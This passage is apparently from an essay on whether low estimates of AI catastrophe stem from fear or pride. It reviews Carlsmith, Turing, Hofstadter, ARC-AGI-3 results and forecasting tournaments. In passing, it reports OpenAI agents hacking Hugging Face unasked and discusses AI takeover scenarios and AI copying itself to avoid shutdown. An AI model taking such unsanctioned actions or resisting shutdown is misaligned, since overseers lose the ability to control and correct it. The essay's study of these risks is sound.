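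Carlsmith's main example is himself. In 2021, he published a report that put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He had also given a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then. Together these figures implied that, if such systems arrived, he would put the danger at only

5 / 65 ≈ 8%.

He soon realized he expected to be far more frightened than that if he faced machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, and he more than doubled his estimate.

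Some people can coherently expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace about a woman in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her. Her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. She is therefore 80% confident that she will pass that point without seeing a sign and raise her estimate to 10%. Similarly, a person who thinks superintelligent AI is likely but probably harmless should expect her worry to grow as it approaches. But the woman in the boat can foresee a rise of only two points, not a leap to 50%.

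Expecting to be more afraid later is not always a reason to worry now. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely to her once she is on the plane, and she should ignore this when she books the ticket. By the same logic, a person may decline to read frightening stories about AI because she expects them to raise her estimate of the risk whether or not they are true. Carlsmith considers it a judgment call whether to trust such a reaction, but he generally trusts his future self more than his present self, because his future self will have seen more evidence.

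Defensive minimization requires that a low figure fall short of the person's own expectations and that distress be the cause. Carlsmith's essay offers a way to show the first but much less evidence for the second. He recalls that when he began working on AI risk, he met many people who accepted the arguments without feeling worried. He thought they just found the danger hard to picture and were not protecting their mental health, "or at least, not very consciously". When he asked someone at his office how to imagine AI killing everyone, the answer was "whirling knives". He thinks embarrassment, status and group loyalty do more than respect for past figures to stop people changing their minds.

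An estimate can also fail his test because the person giving it never thought about it properly. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰, and her questioner accuses her of a wildly incoherent jump. Her inconsistency comes from having no settled probability, not from avoidance, and many people who say "1%" about AI may not have a settled probability either.

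### An endless literature

The woman who says 3% has good reasons to refuse when people tell her to read more. Unlike a Huntington's test, which settles the question in one appointment, no book settles whether AI will kill everyone. People publish new arguments every week, so a critic can always name something she hasn't read. If she is a nurse and none of her decisions depend on the answer, a month of study would be a heavy burden and wouldn't change anything she does.

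The reading can also be difficult. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay had read it at least twice and used a GPT model to simplify parts of it, but still didn't understand it.

This reply justifies not reading, but not every figure a non-reader might give. If she thinks studying the question might well alarm her and wouldn't otherwise reassure her, she can reach 4.4% with one multiplication. The reply also doesn't cover cases where reading would take little effort. Golman and colleagues warn that people can use the effort of getting information to excuse, even to themselves, avoiding it for other reasons. The engineer has less excuse than the nurse, because her choice of job may depend on the answer and she can follow the arguments more quickly.

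### Avoiding information about AI itself

In a recent experiment, people refused free information from an AI system, though out of guilt or self-interest rather than fear. Participants in Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, made loan decisions with the help of an AI system that predicted who would default. When explanations revealed that the system penalized women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. When their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when the explanations were purely financial. Their position resembles that of an engineer who would rather not know what her work might lead to. Bengio says he once preferred to look the other way.

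A second experiment in the same research also found an innocent reason for ignoring useful information. Participants undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate, because they didn't think through how they would use them.

Avoidance might also spread through an organization. Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025) model people whose ignorance harms each other's prospects, and show that this ignorance can be contagious in some conditions and self-limiting in others. In an AI laboratory, colleagues who ignore a danger make it worse, which could make the truth more painful for everyone else to face.

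Most of the evidence about AI's effect on people's own lives concerns jobs, and it measures what people believe, not whether they avoid information. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) found that workers underestimated the risk that machines would take over their occupation, especially where the risk was high. That could be denial, but it could also be ignorance, since people who don't know a risk and guess near the middle will underestimate the high ones. Ignorance fits better with the finding that workers became more concerned when the researchers told them the real figure.

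More recent results show little sign of denial among the people most exposed to automation. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that 40% of white-collar workers were concerned about AI replacing them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers, and that early evidence suggests automation may come in white-collar occupations. However, people can talk about losing a job and prepare for it, so these workers might still avoid thinking about extinction.

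Climate change is a closer parallel, because it threatens everyone. *Who Avoids Climate News?* (2025) examined eight countries and found that emotions had only a limited influence on avoidance, and that this influence varied by country. Fear, anger and stress mattered little except in India and Japan. People who avoided climate news tended to be younger or on the political right, and one of the main reasons they avoided it was a low opinion of the news itself.

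## Discounting machine ability to protect human distinctiveness

Someone who has read all the arguments about AI can still give a low estimate of the risk because they doubt that machines will ever be capable enough to be dangerous. The mathematician Alan Turing suspected that wishes lay behind some of this doubt when only a few electronic computers existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered several objections to the idea that machines could think, including one he called the "heads in the sand" objection. It holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines can't think.

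Turing thought that people seldom say this openly, but that the feeling affects most who consider the subject. They like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and if humans are necessarily superior, they are in no danger of losing their "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be quite strong in intellectual people, who value thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not consider the argument substantial enough to need refuting, and suggested that it would be more appropriate to offer consolation, perhaps to be found in the transmigration of souls.

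Losing control to machines is close to what people now fear from AI, but people can also dread being surpassed by machines that never harm anyone. A mathematician might feel worthless because a program can prove in an afternoon what took her ten years. Terror management theorists would trace even this distress to the fear of death, since they think self-esteem protects people from that fear, but wounded pride could explain it just as well.

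If she then insists that machines will never really reason, and gives a low p(doom) on that basis, her case fits the definition of defensive minimization only loosely. She is avoiding the thought that machines will surpass her, and her low estimate of catastrophe is a side effect.

Turing attributed only some doubts about machines to pride. People claimed that no machine would ever be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love or do something really new. He thought they mostly based these claims on the thousands of machines they had seen, all of them ugly and each useful for one narrow purpose. People who conclude from this that machines have to be like that are generalizing from a poor sample rather than protecting themselves.

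### How doubts about ability lower a p(doom)

Suppose a woman thinks that highly capable AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that less capable AI couldn't cause one. If she gives highly capable AI a 90% chance of arriving, her p(doom) is

0.90 × 0.10 = 9%.

If she gives it only a 20% chance of arriving, her p(doom) is

0.20 × 0.10 = 2%.

She considers highly capable AI equally dangerous in both cases, and she may never have felt afraid of it. Even if someone convinced her that highly capable AI would certainly cause a catastrophe, she couldn't put the probability of one above 20%.

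Discounting machine ability can explain only some low estimates. It could explain Newport's, because he doubts that current systems can become superintelligent, but not Marcus's, because his argument is meant to hold even if they do.

Ordinary people seem to connect ability with danger, at least sometimes. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report a pilot study with 331 people in the United Kingdom. One group read that experts expect AI to become far more intelligent than any human, and the other read that experts think it is unlikely ever to match human intelligence. Participants then rated how dangerous AI would be in the near future on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.08 in the first group and 4.05 in the second (d = 0.70). The second group's lower ratings were reasonable and not defensive, because participants were responding to what they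 took to be expert opinion.

In a second pilot, 374 people judged an imaginary system called OmegaAI, which experts in the scenario had found either brilliant or useless at vaccine research. The results pointed slightly the other way. People rated the brilliant version a little less dangerous (4.07 versus 4.39), though the evidence for a difference was weak. In both pilots, people also expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral. Someone who thinks this way could accept that very capable machines are coming and keep her p(doom) low by expecting them to behave well.

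People who feel threatened by machines could also see them as more hostile. If the woman at 9% lowers the chance that highly capable AI arrives from 90% to 45%, but raises the chance that it would cause a catastrophe from 10% to 20%, her overall estimate stays at 9%. Doubting machine intelligence also doesn't always make people feel safe. Some people in YouGov's poll for Yahoo doubted that AI would ever surpass human intelligence but still thought that humans would probably be unable to control it.

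### Experiments on human distinctiveness

According to social identity theory, people compare the groups they identify with to other groups. When their group loses a comparison, they can choose a different one, which psychologists call social creativity. Supporters of a losing football team, for example, might say that it plays more attractively. Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, proposed that people also do this on behalf of humanity. Their preliminary study found that an AI system's victory over a human champion at the board game Go threatened the idea of humans as rational and refined. They expected people to compensate by placing more value on other human attributes.

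Santoro and Monin tested a similar idea in *The AI Effect* (2023), which reports five studies with 5,111 people. They first had 200 people rate how capable humans and AI were on 20 attributes. The participants rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for ten, such as using logic and language, and large for the other ten, such as having beliefs, a personality and relationships. About 800 people then read an article about either the "AI revolution" or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the attributes that AI seemed to lack as more essential than those who read about trees did. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the researchers found the same effect when they simply told people that AI was improving.

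The result fits the idea that people defend human distinctiveness, but people may respond this way without feeling threatened. Someone who has just read about a machine that uses logic may naturally think of what it lacks when considering what makes someone human. The researchers had also predicted that participants would play down the attributes humans share with AI, but participants didn't, and logic seemed to them as essential to being human as before.

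Participants were also rating humans, not forecasting what machines would do. Someone could decide that love is the most essential human attribute and still expect superintelligent AI within five years. Changing what she values may even remove her need to underestimate machines. If she takes pride in her friendships, she can more easily admit that a machine reasons better than she does.

Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they wonder whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened. More recent findings are mixed.

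Studies of art come closer to testing how people judge a machine's ability, because participants rate something that a machine has supposedly made. In four experiments with 1,708 people, *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) found that people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. The paper argues that AI art threatens a worldview in which artistic creativity belongs only to humans. Because the artwork was the same, its quality can't explain the difference. But the label also tells people how the work came about. *New psychology research reveals why people prefer human-created artwork to AI-created artwork* (Dolan, 2023) describes a separate study that found a similar bias, in which the story behind a work and the effort it seemed to have taken played a crucial role. People may therefore prefer human-made art without feeling threatened by AI or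 doubting its ability, just as many people would pay more for a hand-carved chair than for an identical one from a factory.

Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, found that seeing creative work made people more confident in their own ability at the same task when they believed it was by AI than when they believed it was by a human peer. If the AI's work had felt like a threat, their confidence should have fallen, unless they were reassuring themselves. But they may simply have already had a low opinion of AI's creativity.

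Another set of experiments fits the theory even less well. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when AI systems displayed social and emotional abilities, people attributed a more humanlike mind to the systems and came to see actual people as less human. The theory would predict the opposite, since people should defend what makes humans special most when machines come close to having it. In one experiment, according to LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, people who had seen robots display emotional behaviour, such as dancing, were more willing to support practices like replacing workers' meals with shakes. People saw other humans as more human only when the robots had extreme abilities that no human has.

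Many people rate machines' mental capacities very low. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities, including AI systems. They placed the AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in agency, which includes planning and acting, and considered ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. The agency ratings look too low for systems that could already write working software, but they don't reveal a motive. Some participants may have given low ratings because they had only seen chatbots answer questions, never carry out a plan. Participants also held a self-driving Tesla as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, so they weren't denying machines every humanlike quality.

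### Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is an example of the kind of person Turing had in mind. He won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and has spent much of his career studying subtle aspects of human thought, such as how people see analogies. He was still energetically criticizing language models at the time of GPT-3. In a 2023 interview, however, he described their progress as terrifying.

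*Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a forum post about an interview with Hofstadter, quotes him as saying that the speed of progress had caught him off guard and felt like "an oncoming tsunami". He thought it conceivable that AI systems would destroy humanity, and that if they didn't, they might still make it "a small, almost insignificant phenomenon". The Lifeboat Foundation's *Gödel, Escher, Bach author Doug Hofstadter on why today's AI terrifies him* reproduces the headings of a video of the interview, which include "I feel diminished, inferior". So he was troubled by the loss of human importance as well as by the possibility of extinction.

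His earlier scepticism could have been a defence against these feelings. The post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* notes that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. If so, he was already worried while his public criticism was reassuring other people. But he may have believed that the particular systems he criticized were poor and still worried about later ones.

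He also had ordinary reasons for doubt. He had thought that AI would take hundreds of years. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes him telling an interviewer that he would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. Someone with no pride in human thought could have made the same mistake. When the models did what he had thought they couldn't, he accepted a conclusion he found traumatic and decided that the human mind was less mysterious than he had imagined when he wrote his books. If pride had lowered his estimate of machine ability, it did not stop him from raising that estimate in response to the evidence.

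Hofstadter was still critical of AI in the month that his reversal attracted attention. He called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience of the world outside text as perfectly reliable authorities, according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023). A person can therefore point out the weaknesses of AI without denying that it is powerful.

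### Moving the goalposts

Santoro and Monin began their research after the program AlphaGo started beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people who discussed such milestones often sounded defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do. Monin told Simmons that with each advance, people said it wasn't real intelligence, only mimicry and pattern matching. Turing had met a similar reaction when he described how a machine might do something supposedly impossible. People thought the method "rather base" and were unimpressed.

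Critics call this way of discounting machine ability moving the goalposts. Someone might say that machines aren't intelligent because they can't play Go, then say that Go never required intelligence once a machine wins at it. By changing the standard, they can keep putting the chance of highly capable AI at 20% however much machines improve.

A recent test, ARC-AGI-3, shows how hard it can be to decide whether a change of standard is defensive. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of simple games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. On each level, the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and an AI system takes 100, it scores

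(10 / 100)² = 1%.

When the test came out in March 2026, untrained people could solve every game, and the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists the first perfect score, achieved by GPT-6.2 in November. Both scores came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models that preserves their reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects.

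*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the ARC Prize foundation, called the September result a major milestone but said the foundation was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize was already considering new tests, on open-ended innovation and on AI that improves itself. A critic could see this as moving the goalposts. ARC Prize anticipated that objection, saying it had made clear at launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. That warning isn't in the launch paper, but the paper does call the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target" and says ARC Prize expects to need new versions of the test as AI advances.

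Other evidence also counts against a defensive motive. ARC Prize had expected humans to keep needing fewer actions than machines, and it reported that this prediction had failed. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also changed a rule in the machines' favour. At launch, its official scores excluded results that relied on extra software around a model, but it now reports results from the adapted setup beside the standard ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considered general-purpose settings fair if all users could access them and nobody had developed them for the test. When OpenAI's o3 did unexpectedly well on the first ARC test in December 2024, he wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating (quoted in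 Willison, 2024).

People may also revise a test because they have learned what it measures. Chess seemed to require general intelligence until programs that could only play chess beat the best human players. ARC Prize had a similar reason to replace its earlier puzzles. While solving them, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' numbering of colours, although nobody had given it the numbering or named the test. It had probably seen many similar puzzles in training, so a high score was weaker evidence that it could handle something new. The replacement, ARC-AGI-3, also has limits, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a game.

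But learning that a test has limits doesn't justify ignoring the result. Suppose that in March a woman gave highly capable AI a 20% chance of arriving and cited the models' failure on ARC-AGI-3 as a reason. If failure counted against its arrival, success has to count in favour. Say she thought there was a 50% chance of a near-perfect score by the end of the year if highly capable AI was on its way, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. After the September result, she should put the chance that it is on its way at

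(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 56%.

If she still thinks such AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, her p(doom) rises from 2% to about 5.6%.

She might instead decide that the games measured less than she had thought, in which case their solution should change her estimate less. But then the failure in March was also weaker evidence, and she should reverse any reduction she made because of it. If she does neither and just names a harder test, she is moving the goalposts. Pride in human uniqueness is only one possible reason. She may also have defended her old estimate in public and be reluctant to admit she was wrong.

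## Reasons for low estimates that owe nothing to fear

Many people who think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone have reasons that could persuade someone with no fear of extinction and no pride in human intelligence. Since 2022, researchers have collected forecasts and arguments from people who hold this view, and some of the forecasts can now be checked against what has happened.

### Arguments for a low figure

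Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, without dying out. A standard rule puts the chance of something that has never happened in n trials at 1/(n + 2) for the next trial. Here that gives

1 / 3,002 ≈ 0.03% per century.

The estimate depends on what AI is compared to. People did not live alongside machines more intelligent than themselves in any of those centuries. Someone who compares AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species will start from a much higher estimate, because humans helped wipe out large mammals on most continents.

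A low estimator may also count steps. For AI to kill everyone this century, people would have to build extremely capable systems, and those systems would have to acquire goals that conflict with human survival. People would have to deploy them widely and then fail to correct them. The systems would have to gain enough power to kill on a huge scale, and they would have to reach everyone, including people on remote islands. If each of these six steps has a 40% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all six is

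0.40⁶ ≈ 0.4%.

If a catastrophe requires six steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, its probability is about 26%. Two people who disagree by a factor of two about each step can end up with estimates 64 times apart without either being afraid. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to reach his 5% estimate in 2021. This method can mislead, because splitting a scenario into more steps lowers the product unless the probability of each step rises to compensate. Worried forecasters also use the argument in reverse, listing everything that has to go right for humanity to survive.

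Other critics share Marcus's complaint that nobody has properly explained the last steps. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) advises asking anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen. He says the usual answer is that a very powerful AI will "figure it out", which he calls magic. He cites a RAND report whose researchers could not show in any of their scenarios that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but could not rule it out either. A worried reader can reply that people can predict an outcome without knowing the steps, as when she knows a chess program will beat her but not which moves it will play.

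Hamiel also objects that predictions of imminent extinction assume AI will rapidly improve itself, and he sees no evidence of that. This objection looked weaker two months later, when Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that AI was speeding up research and could create a runaway loop.

Other sceptics expect very capable AI systems but doubt that they would try to take power. Skill at chemistry or programming doesn't require ambition, and developers train their systems to do what people ask. The standard example of a machine pursuing a harmless goal to a disastrous end is a runaway paperclip factory, which Hamiel thinks people would notice long before it killed everyone. The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 is evidence that AI systems can do harmful things nobody asked for. Concluding that they would seize control of the world requires a further argument,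 which a calm person could find unconvincing.

People who give low estimates also expect AI to spread slowly and people to respond to its dangers. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped run the largest study of such forecasts, says the less worried participants expected limits on data or new regulations to slow progress. They were also more hopeful about alignment and more confident that people would refuse to use systems they considered risky. Gradual adoption by businesses would also give people more time to find and fix faults.

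Governments have shown some willingness to act. On 12 June 2026, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension applied to models already released, so it is only modest evidence that governments would stop a dangerous one in time.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations outsiders can't understand. He thinks critics should challenge this framing rather than the probabilities. If someone with Ball's views were pressed for a figure and said "1%", the answer might mostly express distrust of the people who had made the question seem urgent.

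### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, who had earned the title with unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The median answers about AI were:

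| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Human extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% | 12% |

The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their low figures seriously, but they built it on questions that resolved within a few years. The experts may also have been unusually worried. About 42% of them had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts who started the tournament dropped out.

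Superforecasters gave lower figures than experts for other dangers too, so their scepticism was not specific to AI. But nuclear war is also frightening, and avoidance could have lowered those estimates too. Their forecast of economic growth is more informative. They gave a 2% to 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, while AI experts gave 25%. Fear of extinction is unlikely to make people doubt that the economy will grow quickly. A general expectation that the world changes slowly would explain both the growth forecast and the low estimates of catastrophe.

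Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed as the risk of embarrassing feedback receded. This resembles Krizan and Windschitl's verifiability constraint. But Karger and colleagues' evidence for it concerns the most worried participants, whose forecasts were especially extreme for the distant future but not for the near future.

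### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute then studied the disagreement more closely in an eight-week project in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts, and the worried group had 11 experts. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds.

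The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, more than twice as long as the median worried participant, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

Both groups expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Discounting machine ability to protect human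 pride would therefore be a poor explanation for the sceptics' low estimates.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. Sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The median sceptic expected that in 2450 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping events, while the median worried participant said 2045.

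A belief in slow change explains the sceptics' answers at least as well as fear does. A date of 2450 could reflect psychological distancing, since every participant will have died long before then. But people distancing themselves from powerful AI would hardly have given it a 90% chance of arriving this century, and many of the sceptics regarded their own figures for existential risk as worryingly high.

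Sceptics who were unpersuaded by theory said that real demonstrations would change their views. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organization would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

The definition of catastrophe may explain part of the gap. The study counted only extinction or a collapse that left humanity tiny or economically ruined for a million years. One reader who was worried about AI estimated that this covered about a quarter of the takeovers he expected, because machines could take control while the economy kept running. Hamiel, a sceptic, calls extinction preposterous but says his p(doom) is "certainly higher than 0" if it includes losing power.

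The Forecasting Research Institute asked how much of the disagreement might come from motivated thinking, or from worldviews that are hard to put into words, in either group. One commenter thought the worried experts had more reason to be biased, because they would be some of the most important people in history if they were right. Superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2%.

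### What experts say now

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimates and compares them with forecasts that four leading AI models made in September.

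| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The panel's overall expert estimate for 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, even though AI advanced much faster than expected in between. The difference is probably mainly due to the panel containing different people. Finding out whether experts have become calmer would require following the same experts over time.

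The gap between 2% and 6% is weak evidence of human avoidance, even if the AI models have no fear of death. The models learned from human writing, including a great deal about AI risk, and they disagreed with one another, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test that July, but performance on questions with known answers doesn't establish who is right about catastrophe.

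The panel's forecasts of smaller disasters are better evidence that its members weren't generally refusing to think about danger. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62%, and the public only 35%. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A person can therefore expect serious harm from AI and still have a reason to give extinction a low probability. Avoidance could still play a part in the low extinction estimates, since 50 deaths are much easier to contemplate than everyone's.

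Surveys with a lower threshold for catastrophe produce much higher figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The survey's examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, whereas 10% of humanity is about 800 million people.

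Estimates also depend on who answers. In *Survey of AI safety leaders (2026)*, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the probability of extinction by 2100. Like the safety researchers in Field's survey, they had chosen work that attracts worried people, so their estimates could be far above the critics' even if fear affected no one's answer.

### Percentages and odds

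The way researchers ask can change the public's estimates more than any plausible amount of fear. Alongside the 2022 tournament, they surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample had to complete the phrase "1 in X". They first saw ten examples, which included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming American president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was now 1 in 30 million. The first figure is higher by a factor of

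0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000.

For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The follow-up introduced both the odds and the rare examples, so we can't tell which of them mattered more. People usually see percentages between 1 and 99, and someone who means "possible but extremely unlikely" may choose 1% because it looks like the bottom of the scale. The lightning example may also have drawn answers down towards it. To separate the two effects, researchers could give one group rare examples as percentages and another group common examples as odds. Experts with settled views are probably less susceptible, but their answers can be unstable too. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median probability given for extinction from AI was 5%. Other respondents were asked only about extinction caused by humans failing to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though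 this is just one way AI could cause extinction.

A person may give a figure as low as one in a million because of the comparison they have in mind. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has declined to give an exact figure but considers extinction by AI less likely than extinction by an asteroid. Someone who starts from the probability of extinction by an asteroid will end up far below 1%. A researcher looking for defensive minimization would have to ask everyone in the same format, because differences in format could easily affect the answers more than fear does.

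### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025, the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more severely. These are the probabilities they had given in 2022 to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
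|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics problems (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Later forecasts were also too low. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He compared many such predictions with events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right, however,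 that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, which fits the sceptics' argument about slow diffusion.

Forecasters who gave low estimates have since revised their views on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* records that they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 in a separate survey after the tournament. By the spring of 2026, the panel's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, they expected it around 2047, three years earlier than the experts did. The definitions and some of the people had changed, so these figures show the direction of the revision better than its size.

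The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a better comparison, because 264 panelists answered the same question twice, nine months apart. They rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters, who were the more sceptical group, raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed about half of the gap between them. In November 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel also brought forward its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton reported.

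*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026 (2026)* shows forecasters pushing their dates for AGI back in 2025 and bringing them forward in 2026. Someone who chose a late date for comfort would have welcomed the first change and resisted the second. We would need a closer test to show whether people respond equally to alarming and reassuring evidence.

A new date should often change an estimate of risk as well. Suppose a woman accepts the expert panel's medians for 2100, which are 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and considers no other possibility. If she gives rapid progress a 25% chance, her overall estimate is

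0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

If the events of 2026 raise that chance to 75%, her estimate should double to 8%. The sceptics in the 2023 study would have less reason to change their estimates, because they already expected powerful AI and based their low figures on other arguments.

### Caution makes the same mistake

A person who dreads powerful AI might underestimate its progress, but so might anyone who expects trends to slow down. Expecting less change usually makes forecasts more accurate. Across the tournament's resolved questions, a simple rule of predicting no change did better than the typical individual. Caution also helped superforecasters with green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Wishful thinking could explain why both groups were too hopeful about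 hydrogen, a welcome technology, and too doubtful about AI, which many people fear, but not why superforecasters expected less change than experts in both cases.

Worried people made the mistake as well. Karger told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues had compared the third of participants most concerned about AI with the third least concerned. The two groups' median short-term forecasts hardly differed. If fear had led people to play down both AI's progress and its danger, those with the lowest estimates of risk should have expected noticeably less progress.

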